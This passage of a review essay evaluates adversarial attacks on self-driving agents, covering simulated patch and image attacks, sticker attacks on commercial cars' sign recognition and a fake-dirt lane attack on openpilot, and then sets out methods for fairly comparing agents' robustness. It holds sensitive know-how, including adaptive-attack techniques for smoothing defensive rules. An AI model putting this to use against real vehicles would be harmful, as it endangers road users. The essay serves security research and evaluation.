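The study's abstract mentions several lighting conditions, but the study reports no experiments that varied the weather or time of day. Wong and colleagues varied the lighting only when preparing the patch.

### Four attacks in sun and rain

*Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, a 2022 experience report, varied the weather. Its target was Learning by Cheating (LBC), an older agent that predicts waypoints from a camera image, the car's speed and a route command. Each run ended when the car reached its destination, hit something or ran out of time.

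The study ran each of four configurations 30 times without an attack, then repeated all the runs with each of four attacks, which altered the camera image at every step. The table shows how many of each set of 30 runs ended in a collision.

| Route | Weather | No attack | Spatial Transformation | HopSkipJump | NewtonFool | Basic Iterative Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, one right turn | clear noon, wet noon, hard rain, clear sunset | 2 | 1 | 3 | 17 | 30 |
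| Town 2, one right turn | the same four | 2 | 2 | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Town 1, several turns and crossings | wet sunset, soft rain at sunset | 2 | 4 | 13 | 30 | 30 |
| Town 2, several turns and crossings | the same two | 13 | 11 | 26 | 30 | 30 |

With Spatial Transformation, which rotates and shifts the image, the car completed 97 of 120 runs, compared with 96 without an attack. The settings allowed rotations of up to 160 degrees and shifts of up to 80 per cent of the image. An agent could hardly drive normally with changes that large, so the attack probably left most frames nearly unchanged. All four attacks come from a toolbox used mainly on image classifiers. This one searches for a rotation or shift that changes the predicted class, but LBC predicts waypoints rather than classes. Its good driving is therefore weak evidence that it can withstand rotated images.

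The Basic Iterative Method, a white-box attack very similar to PGD, made the car immediately turn right, run off the road and crash before reaching a traffic light in all 120 runs. NewtonFool, the other white-box attack, looks for a nearby image in which the network is less confident of its original answer. It made the car unstable in its lane and caused 99 collisions.

HopSkipJump starts with a large perturbation and shrinks it for as long as the network is still fooled. It was less destructive but still caused 56 collisions, and the car ran 48 per cent of the red lights it met, compared with 7 per cent without an attack.

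### Did the rain make the attack stronger?

The study states that most crashes under HopSkipJump happened in bad weather, but it gives no reason and no separate figures for each kind of weather. The choice of routes alone could explain the pattern. The car drove the two longer routes only in wet conditions, and 39 of the 56 collisions happened on them. These routes also had more turns, where the unstable waypoints did the most damage.

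Weather can also cause crashes without any help from an attacker. On the longer route in Town 2, LBC crashed in 13 of 30 undisturbed runs, and the study suggests that bad weather may have contributed. To find out whether rain strengthens an attack, one has to subtract these ordinary crashes:

extra effect in rain = (rain with attack − rain without) − (clear with attack − clear without)

Suppose a car crashes in 2 of 30 runs in clear weather and 8 of 30 in rain, and an attack raises these numbers to 10 and 16. Most of the crashes under attack happen in rain, but the attack adds eight crashes in both conditions. Rain makes ordinary driving harder here, but it doesn't increase the effect of the attack.

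HopSkipJump added 1, 12, 11 and 13 collisions to the four configurations, in the order of the table. The short route in Town 2, which included clear weather, had about as many additional collisions as the two wet routes. As a share of the runs that did not end in a collision without the attack, the additional collisions amount to 4, 43, 39 and 76 per cent, which makes the longer route in Town 2 the most vulnerable. Neither calculation isolates the effect of the weather, because the route changed along with it.

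The other attacks don't show whether bad weather makes an attack more effective either. The Basic Iterative Method caused a crash in every run, so bad weather could not raise the crash rate, and Spatial Transformation had no clear effect in any weather.

Rain could plausibly strengthen this kind of attack by making the lane markings harder to see, so that a smaller disturbance could mislead the agent. The study altered the images after the simulated camera had recorded them, so the rain could not blur or hide the perturbation. But water, dirt and poor light can obscure the pattern of a printed patch, so bad weather might weaken a patch attack even while it makes the agent less reliable.

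### The same kind of turn in two towns

The two short routes, each a single right turn in the same weather, allow a rough comparison between towns. Without an attack, LBC completed 27 of 30 runs in Town 1 and 26 in Town 2, so an ordinary driving test would not have revealed the difference that appeared under attack. Under HopSkipJump, it still completed 27 runs in Town 1 but only 15 in Town 2. Under NewtonFool, it completed 13 and 7.

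Familiarity is a likely explanation for the difference between the towns. LBC had learned to drive in Town 1 and had never trained in Town 2, and an agent may have less margin for error on streets it doesn't know. Traffic may also have contributed, since there were 20 other vehicles in Town 1 and 15 in Town 2, and the two turns may have had different shapes.

Boloor and colleagues attacked an agent on its training map and on a test map, so the agent's familiarity with the town changed along with the town there too. None of the closed-loop attack studies discussed so far changes only the town. Most use a single town, such as Town 2 (Wong and colleagues), Town 1 (Sahu and colleagues) or Town 4 (Fernandez and colleagues). Some of the differences between their results could therefore come from the streets rather than the agents or the attacks.

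### Sign attacks on four commercial cars

Tests on real cars include factors that a simulator leaves out, such as the printed attack, the car's camera and the manufacturer's software. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. Each could recognise stop signs, speed limit signs or both and display them to the driver. The researchers do not say which result belongs to which manufacturer.

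Wang and colleagues reproduced three published attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, that use printed stickers to hide a sign from a car. The cars' software was secret, so they optimised the stickers against two public object detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. Two detectors, three attacks and five pairings of car and sign gave 30 combinations, each of which they tested three times. Without stickers, the cars recognised the signs in every run.

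| Attack | Year | Transfer success in the original paper | Success on the commercial cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 2018 | 18.9% | 10% |
| SIB | 2019 | 46.1% | 10% |
| FTE | 2022 | 89.8% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 51.6 per cent in the original papers to 6.67 per cent on the cars. Even the attack with the best published transfer rate fooled none of them. The only two attacks that succeeded hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs, but neither could hide a speed limit sign from it.

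Three runs per combination are too few to rule out an occasional success. An attack that works 30 per cent of the time would fail all three runs about a third of the time. But all 84 runs across 28 combinations failed, so the overall success rate is unlikely to be much higher than reported.

Wang and colleagues ran these tests on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, at 25,000 to 30,000 lux. The two successes show that a printed pattern can fool a car's camera in strong daylight. The CARLA tests could not show this because the simulated patch was unlit. Neither success shows how well the attacks would work in rain or at dusk.

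The cars travelled at only 8 kilometres per hour, so they took 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign. At 50 kilometres per hour, they would have taken 3.6 seconds. Hiding a sign might be easier at normal speeds because the cars would have less time to recognise it.

Earlier claims about commercial cars were based on tests of fewer vehicles. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system and reported that its altered signs worked consistently in real driving. The later results suggest that success against one car does not reliably predict success against another. Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts all sales of five brands, although they tested one model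 from each of four.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' software stored signs in memory. They showed a stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four car models responded every time as if the sign were still there, because they had stored the sign with its location and cleared it only after passing that spot. An ordinary object tracker usually drops an undetected object within three seconds.

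This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has n chances to detect a sign, and the attack works with probability p at each of them. If the chances are independent, the probabilities of success are

hiding a real sign: pⁿ

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector has ten independent chances to recognise a sign, an attack that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time at each chance succeeds on only 35 per cent of approaches, because it must work all ten times. A fake sign has to fool the detector only once, so one that works 10 per cent of the time at each chance succeeds on 65 per cent of approaches. Real chances are not independent, because stickers that work at 20 metres will often work at 19 as well.

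Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this reasoning to earlier attacks. The success rates of some attacks fell from about 50–90 per cent by the usual measures to 6.6 per cent or less, even with white-box access.

But memory cannot explain every failed attack on the commercial cars, because the only car without it still recognised the stop sign in all 18 attacked runs. The only car that the stickers fooled had memory, so in the runs where the attack succeeded, the stickers must have prevented detection throughout the approach. The cars' networks probably also differed from the public detectors in ways that stopped most of the stickers from transferring.

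### A false lane on a real road

*Dirty Road Can Attack* tested the automated lane centring in openpilot, which steers the car. Openpilot is open source, and owners can install it in many ordinary cars. The tested versions date from 2019 or earlier, so the results describe an old system.

The attack used a large grey patch on the road with a pattern that looked like dirt. Its designers had no access to a private test track and could not safely put the patch on a public road, so they tested different stages of the attack separately.

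| Test | Patch | Vehicle | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | added to real camera images | calculated motion | as recorded | left the lane in 97.5–100% of cases |
| Simulator | virtual | virtual | 105 and 72 km/h | hit a barrier or truck in every run |
| Model road at 1:12 scale | printed | none, camera on a tripod | stationary | openpilot chose to steer about 20–26° left |
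| Toyota Camry | none, false lane data inserted | real | 45 km/h | hit cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs |

The test on the model road checked whether a printed patch would still work through openpilot's own camera. Without the patch, openpilot steered 0.9 degrees to the right. With it, the intended steering stayed at 20 to 25 degrees to the left under 12 lighting conditions. The camera's automatic exposure kept most of the images similar, which helped the attack.

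The lighting ranged from 15 to 1,210 lux, roughly from dusk to noon on an overcast day. Even the brightest setting had about a twentieth of the light in which Wang and colleagues tested their stickers. The experiment did not include rain, motion blur or sharp shadows.

The Camry test covered the later stages by replacing the lane-detection network's output with false lane lines from the simulator. The car steered into cardboard boxes beside its lane, which it never touched in ten runs without the attack. The lane departure warning did not sound because it used the same false lane lines. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs with the attack, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency braking never intervened. Cardboard may reflect radar too weakly to trigger the brakes, so the car might have reacted differently to a real truck.

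These tests support each part of the attack, but they don't replace a drive over a printed patch. The Camry received the false lane lines exactly as planned, whereas a real patch would have to keep producing them as the car moved, the light changed and the camera vibrated.

A limit on how quickly the car can steer also reduces the effect of a brief error. Openpilot could change the steering angle by at most 1.25 degrees between two camera images, so at 72 kilometres per hour, one completely wrong image would move the car sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres. It would be hard to push such a car out of its lane by attacking occasional images, as Sahu and colleagues did in simulation, although the attack could still trigger the brakes.

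### Newer tests with small cars and real images

Some recent studies test the whole path from camera to wheels, but on small vehicles. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) used two research cars that drive at 1 to 2 metres per second in controlled light. A network chooses a point on the road ahead, and a simple controller steers towards it.

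One attack projected false lane lines onto the track, where the car's real camera had to pick them up. It caused large steering errors and hardly affected the car's computer. PGD also disturbed the steering, but the car's own computer had to generate the altered images, so it processed fewer frames. The software has 33 milliseconds for each image. A simulator that pauses while the attack runs doesn't show this slowdown, which could itself make a car drive worse or reveal the attack.

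*Beyond Crash* (2026) uses patches to lead a vehicle along a route the attacker chooses. It also combines simulation with a small car, with closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive followed by tests of a Donkey Car in two indoor settings. Because the two settings differ in floor, lighting and track layout at the same time, the tests can show whether an attack works in more than one place but not which difference matters.

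Other researchers test with real or realistic images instead. Geng and colleagues generate realistic camera images for their closed-loop tests because simulated scenes look too different from the data many agents were trained on. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested adversarial patches on recordings of real drives from the NAVSIM benchmark. The patches raised the share of plans with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9 to 22.8 per cent for the planner DiffusionDrive.

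On one recorded drive, the patches raised the collision rates of both DiffusionDrive and another planner from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent, but neither planner left the road or entered the wrong lane. This resembles the results of the simulated attacks on TCP and NEAT, in which direction was harder to manipulate than speed. However, the tests on the recorded drive were open-loop, so a small steering error had no chance to grow.

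Researchers can also connect a simulator to a real vehicle. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that passes control commands from CARLA to physical cars and includes ten physical attacks. Such a platform can show the effects of real steering and brakes without a real collision. It can test how sunlight affects a patch only if the patch is printed and the car's own camera films it.

### How the simulator results compare

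The results on commercial cars support the main finding of Wong and colleagues, that a vehicle can still drive correctly when its network makes a mistake. TCP replaces a suspicious direction with the direction of the next GPS target, and three of the four cars keep a sign in memory after their detector stops detecting it. In both cases, information from outside the current image corrects the error.

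The Camry drove into the boxes because openpilot followed its lane lines without comparing them with a map. TCP also left its lane after Wong and colleagues switched off its GPS-based rules. The Camry result therefore makes the simulated steering attacks more credible for agents that have no independent source of direction. It is not evidence that TCP's rules fail to protect it, because openpilot had no comparable rule.

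Claims that attacks transfer between driving agents look weaker after the sign tests. Fernandez and colleagues found that patches made for one VLM agent kept most of their effect on two others. The sign attacks had also transferred between research models, but most of them then failed on commercial cars. Research models often share public training data and network designs, while a manufacturer's system may have little in common with them. High transfer rates between open models are therefore a poor basis for predicting how many cars on the road one poster could fool.

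The road tests don't support attacks that alter the whole camera image. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* notes that a cable usually connects the camera to the computer, so an attacker would have to tamper heavily with the car. The 120 crashes under the Basic Iterative Method show how badly LBC's network can fail, but they don't measure how likely an attacker is to cause such a failure on a road.

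Attacks that made the agent stop were the most reliable in CARLA, and the cars' memory suggests that they would be easier to fool with a fake stop sign than by hiding a real one. But Wang and colleagues tested only hidden signs on the cars, and checked only whether the cars displayed them. A test with fake signs would still have to show that a car brakes for them.

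## What does a fair comparison between agents require?

The sticker attacks on commercial cars failed, perhaps because the cars are hard to fool or perhaps because stickers made for public detectors did not suit them. A fair comparison between driving agents has to distinguish between these explanations. It also has to rule out chance and differences in the roads or in the agents' ordinary driving.

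### The same test for every agent

Each agent should drive the same routes, in the same traffic and weather, against an attacker who knows as much about one agent as about another. The losses of ST-P3 and VAD under attack, for example, come from different tests, so they do not show which agent is weaker.

A comparison is just as misleading when the attacker knows more about one agent than another. If researchers have the weights of one agent but attack another through a substitute network, the second result depends partly on how closely that agent resembles the substitute. Zeng and colleagues say that transferred attacks lose strength because the substitute differs from the target agent.

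A fair comparison requires agents to do their own steering, as well as drive identical routes. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller can replace the agent's direction with that of the next route point. The rule is almost the same as NEAT's, but it is part of the benchmark rather than the agent. In some scenarios, the controller replaced the agent's steering in more than half of all frames.

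When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues switched the rule off on ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while VAD's hardly changed (52.37 to 52.49). A steering attack on UniAD could therefore fail because of the benchmark, making UniAD look more robust than it is. The rule might also help explain why UniAD lost so much less of its score than VAD to module-wise noise in CARLA, if those tests used a controller with this rule. Repeating them with the rule off would show whether it does.

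### When the attack does not fit the agent

Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the image reaches the network. A tiny change in a pixel then almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. FGSM changes each pixel according to the sign of the gradient, so it changes nothing and the network looks immune. But the attack may still work if the attacker computes the gradient as if the rounding step left values unchanged.

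Athalye, Carlini and Wagner made this problem widely known in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine recently published defences, found that seven interfered with the gradient in some such way, and broke six of those completely and one partially. An attack that takes the defence into account is called an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 defences that their developers had already tested with adaptive attacks, and each defence needed an attack designed for it.

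This work is still hard to automate. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can break published defences without help. The strongest combination of models broke 87 per cent of the defences written as exercises, but only 37 per cent of the real ones.

Driving agents contain similar obstacles even when nobody has added a defence. The planners in *Off the Rails* score a fixed set of possible paths and choose the best, and a choice of this kind has no useful gradient. The attack therefore replaces it, during optimisation only, with a weighted average of all the paths:

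path = Σ softmax(β · score of path v) × path v

A larger β brings the average closer to the single best path. The planner still makes its normal choice when the finished attack is tested.

An attacker could treat the GPS-based rule in NEAT in the same way. The part of the rule that compares the network's direction with the GPS direction is a switch at a difference of 0.2. A smooth version would be

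aim = (1 − w) · α_network + w · α_GPS, where w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(|α_network − α_GPS| − 0.2)))

With k = 50, the GPS direction has a weight of 8 per cent at a difference of 0.15 and 92 per cent at 0.25. The optimiser can then search for errors just inside the limit. Wong and colleagues did not design their patches to produce such errors. If an adapted patch also failed in bends, that would be much stronger evidence that the rule works.

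TransFuser looked robust against the images that Zeng and colleagues had made for SimLingo, but most of the same attacks succeeded once the researchers optimised them for TransFuser.

Sahu and colleagues left adaptive attacks on their detector to future work, partly because an attacker would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. That reason is reasonable for blur and coloured strips, but it does not apply to their ghost objects, which are a digital attack.

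### Equal effort does not mean the same patch

Wong and colleagues gave all three stopping patches the same area, but used a finer pattern for TCP than for NEAT and Rails. They considered a standard patch size unlikely to work on all three agents, which differ in number of cameras and image resolution.

Researchers can attack each agent with the same effort, meaning the same number of optimisation steps or queries, random starting patterns, and settings tried before choosing the best. They should also show that more effort would not have changed the result. If success against agent A levels off after 200 steps but success against agent B is still rising after 500, a comparison at 500 steps understates how vulnerable B is.

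*Off the Rails* used the same loss weights for four planners. This prevents favouritism, but the weights may suit one planner better than another. The planners' scores fell by between 39.8 and 80.1 per cent under the digital attack, and some of that spread could come from how well the weights suited each planner.

### Controls and starting scores

An unattacked run shows whether the agent can drive the route at all. A run with random noise of the same size, strength and position as the attack shows whether the optimised pattern matters. Suppose an attack succeeds in 70 per cent of runs against agent A and 75 per cent against agent B, while random noise causes the same failure in 10 per cent of runs for A and 50 per cent for B. Agent B fails slightly more often under attack, but the optimised pattern adds only 25 percentage points to its failure rate, compared with 60 for A, because B's main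 weakness is that it responds badly to any strange object.

Resistance to attacks is also worth little if the agent ignores its surroundings. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested a program that uses no sensor images, drives at a constant 5 metres per second and steers towards the route's target point. It scored 48.57, less than 5 points below UniAD and VAD under the default controller. No patch could change its driving, so it would come first in any ranking of agents by how little their scores drop under camera attacks.

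When agents start from different scores, their ranking can depend on whether researchers calculate the absolute or relative loss in score. If S₀ is the score without an attack and S₁ the score with it, the absolute loss is S₀ − S₁ and the relative loss is (S₀ − S₁) / S₀. In Sahu and colleagues' tests, TransFuser started from 100 and InterFuser from 74.24.

| Camera attack | Agent | Score under attack | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
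|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, every frame | TransFuser | 0.13 | 99.9 | 99.9% |
| Blur, every frame | InterFuser | 1.47 | 72.8 | 98.0% |
| Ghost objects, ε = 8, every 11th frame | TransFuser | 60 | 40.0 | 40.0% |
| Ghost objects, ε = 8, every 11th frame | InterFuser | 42 | 32.2 | 43.4% |

Under continuous blur, InterFuser loses 27 fewer points than TransFuser, but only because it started with a lower score. With occasional ghost objects, TransFuser loses more points but still scores higher than InterFuser, which loses a larger share of its starting score.

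Relative loss suits version 1.0 of the Leaderboard better than absolute loss does, because that version multiplies penalties. A collision with a vehicle removes 40 per cent of any agent's score, which is 40 points from a score of 100 but about 30 from a score of 74.24. Under version 2.1, the same collision removes 41 per cent from an agent with no other infractions and 29 per cent from one that has already hit a vehicle. Relative loss would therefore make an agent that drives badly without an attack seem more robust, so a study should report scores both with and without the attack.

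### A stated level of success

The digital attack in *Off the Rails* has a success rate of 100 per cent on all four planners, but their collision rates range from 25.8 to 50.7 per cent. The planners are therefore equally vulnerable by success rate, even though one is about twice as likely to crash as another. Researchers should choose the measure before the test so that they can't pick whichever gives the most striking result.

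Agents with similar scores on an ordinary benchmark can still differ in ways that matter for a fair comparison. On the *Bench2Drive* leaderboard, BridgeDrive has a driving score of 86.87 and HiP-AD 86.77. Bulat and colleagues tested both in their corridor between two parked cars. When the gap was too narrow, HiP-AD stopped in 11 of 12 runs, while BridgeDrive hit the cars in all 12.

One proposed measure, decision accuracy, averages two rates: how often the agent passes cleanly when it can, and how often it stops when it must. An agent that always stops scores 0.5. The best learned agent in the tests, TFv6, reached 0.60. The tests did not include attacks, but the measure would suit them well, because a patch that makes the car stop unnecessarily would lower the first rate and a patch that hides an obstacle would lower the second.

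Bench2Drive's comfort score would be a poor way to compare agents under attack. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that it mostly measures how long a car stands still, and that the two have a correlation of 0.97 across eight models. An attack that makes the car stop could therefore raise its comfort score.

Bulat and colleagues also vary one factor, such as the width of the gap, and find the point where an agent's behaviour changes in half the runs. Attack studies could do the same with patch size or ε. For example, reporting that agent A fails at 2 square metres and agent B at 5 would be more informative than reporting the attack's success rate against each agent at a single size, since both rates may be close to zero or 100 per cent.

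### How many runs are enough?

Bulat and colleagues found that a CARLA run with a fixed random seed does not repeat exactly, so one run per setting cannot separate the attack's effect from chance. A few repeats still leave the success rate very uncertain. The stopping patch worked on TCP in all three trials, but the exact 95 per cent interval for its success rate runs from 29 to 100 per cent. Ten successes in ten trials would raise the lower end to 69 per cent, and 30 in 30 would raise it to 88 per cent. Even then, the interval would apply only to that patch on that road.

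Comparing two agents takes more runs. The approximate number needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent when the agents are equal, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 60 and 80 per cent, n is 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 runs per agent. For 80 and 90 per cent, it is about 200. With only ten runs each, there is a 22 per cent chance that the agent with the true rate of 60 per cent will look no better than the other.

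For driving scores, the number of runs needed depends on how much the scores vary between runs. If the standard deviation is 25 points, detecting a difference of 10 points between two agents takes 2 × 7.84 × 25² / 10², or about 98 runs per agent.

Testing both conditions on the same routes can reduce the number of routes needed, because each route serves as its own control. Only routes where the outcome changes provide evidence of a difference. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, the number of routes on which TransFuser++ had a collision fell from seven to four. At best, three routes improved and none got worse. If improvement and deterioration were equally likely, all three changes would go in the same direction 25 per cent of the time. At least six routes would have to change, all in the same direction, to bring this probability below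 5 per cent.

Collecting more frames from each run can't replace doing more runs, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. If each run provides m frames and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, N frames give about as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent frames. With 80 runs of ten frames and a correlation of 0.5, the 800 frames give as much information as about 145 independent ones.

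### What does ± 2.4 mean?

Fernandez and colleagues report total attack success rates per frame of 76.0 ± 2.4 per cent for Dolphins and 73.5 ± 2.6 per cent for OmniDrive. They don't explain what the ± means or give the number of trials. If the ± is a standard error, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −4.4 to 9.4 percentage points. If it is already a 95 per cent interval, the interval for the difference runs from −1.0 to 6.0 points. Both intervals include zero, so these results do not show a clear difference between the two agents.

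The ± could also be the standard deviation between trials, in which case about ten trials might be enough to make the difference clear. But trials would normally vary by much more than 2.4 points, because each has only 8 to 12 frames and a single frame changes its success rate by 8 to 13 points.

LeapVAD's figures add to the doubt. They are 68.4 ± 2.5 at the crosswalk, 81.7 ± 2.7 on the highway and 75.0 ± 3.1 overall. The standard error of an average of two rates cannot exceed the larger of their two standard errors, so at least the 3.1 must be either something other than a standard error or wrong.

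Fernandez and colleagues used a statistical method that accounts for the similarity between frames within a trial, and they report p < 0.001 for every agent. That test compares each agent with and without a patch, so it gives strong evidence that something about the patched scenes changed the advice, but it does not rank the agents. Detecting a true difference between rates of 73.5 and 76.0 per cent would take about 4,700 independent frames per agent.

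### Test beds without a ranking for attacks

The CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 has complete agents with a common interface, so Wong and colleagues could attack three of them without changing their code. But it has no standard attacks, its open-source agents are several years old, and their performance records disappeared in the 2025 move to the EvalAI platform.

Bench2Drive has newer agents and 220 closed-loop routes. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), the routes are about 150 metres long, with one dangerous scenario each, and agents see the test towns during training. Short routes make it easier to identify the cause of a failure. But because agents have already seen the towns, the benchmark is less useful for finding out whether an attack works better in an unfamiliar town. Bench2Drive also does not include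 attacks.

PASS, a platform for testing the security of autonomous driving, offers a more realistic vehicle system, as do Baidu Apollo and Autoware. Wong and colleagues point out that researchers have to assemble their own vehicle and scenarios on such platforms. With this setup, researchers can show that one attack is realistic, but it is hard to compare many agents.

They therefore propose a public leaderboard in CARLA where some teams submit attacks and others submit agents designed to resist them. No such leaderboard appears to exist yet for closed-loop driving. The closest match from 2026 is a competition described in *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026). It attracted 54 teams, who altered camera images and added text to questions about recorded driving scenes. A team's score fell if its images differed too much from the originals,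 and by 1 per cent for each added character, so teams could not win simply by making conspicuous changes.

In the first phase of the competition, the teams knew which model they were attacking. The second phase added Dolphins as a hidden target, and the winner of the first phase finished fifth while the team in 18th place rose to second. The second phase also used new scenes, and teams had changed their methods, so the hidden model may not explain all of the change in rankings. The competition ranked attacks on question answering and didn't include driving or defences.

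Other recent projects cover different parts of the proposal. *ALLUDE* (2026) offers 5,400 combinations of test conditions but measures object detection. *RedPhys* (2026) combines attacks, defences and target models for robots and vehicles, and tests for errors such as wrong action predictions. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) corrupts sensor data and text prompts, but tests path prediction on recorded nuScenes scenes.

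A leaderboard would also have to keep changing its attacks. If they stayed the same, developers could train agents to resist those particular patterns, and the ranking would have the same weakness as a test without adaptive attacks.

### How to judge a new paper

1. Find out what counts as success: a changed output, a changed command, an infraction or a collision. Treat open-loop results as evidence about the network only.
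2. Look for the unattacked and random-noise results of every agent, on the same routes. Without them, the effect of the optimised pattern is unknown.
3. Check who or what controls the car. If the benchmark can overrule the agent's steering, look for results with that function switched off.
4. Ask whether the researchers optimised the attack for each agent, including its rules and controllers, with the same budget. If not, a low success rate is weak evidence of robustness.
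5. Count independent runs and roads, not frames. If all n runs succeeded, the lower limit of the exact 95 per cent interval is 0.025^(1/n).
6. Recalculate the losses in absolute and relative terms, and check the infractions behind them. If the ranking changes, do not rely on it.
7. Look for an interval around the difference between the agents, with a definition of any ±. A p-value for attack against no attack does not show which agent is more robust.
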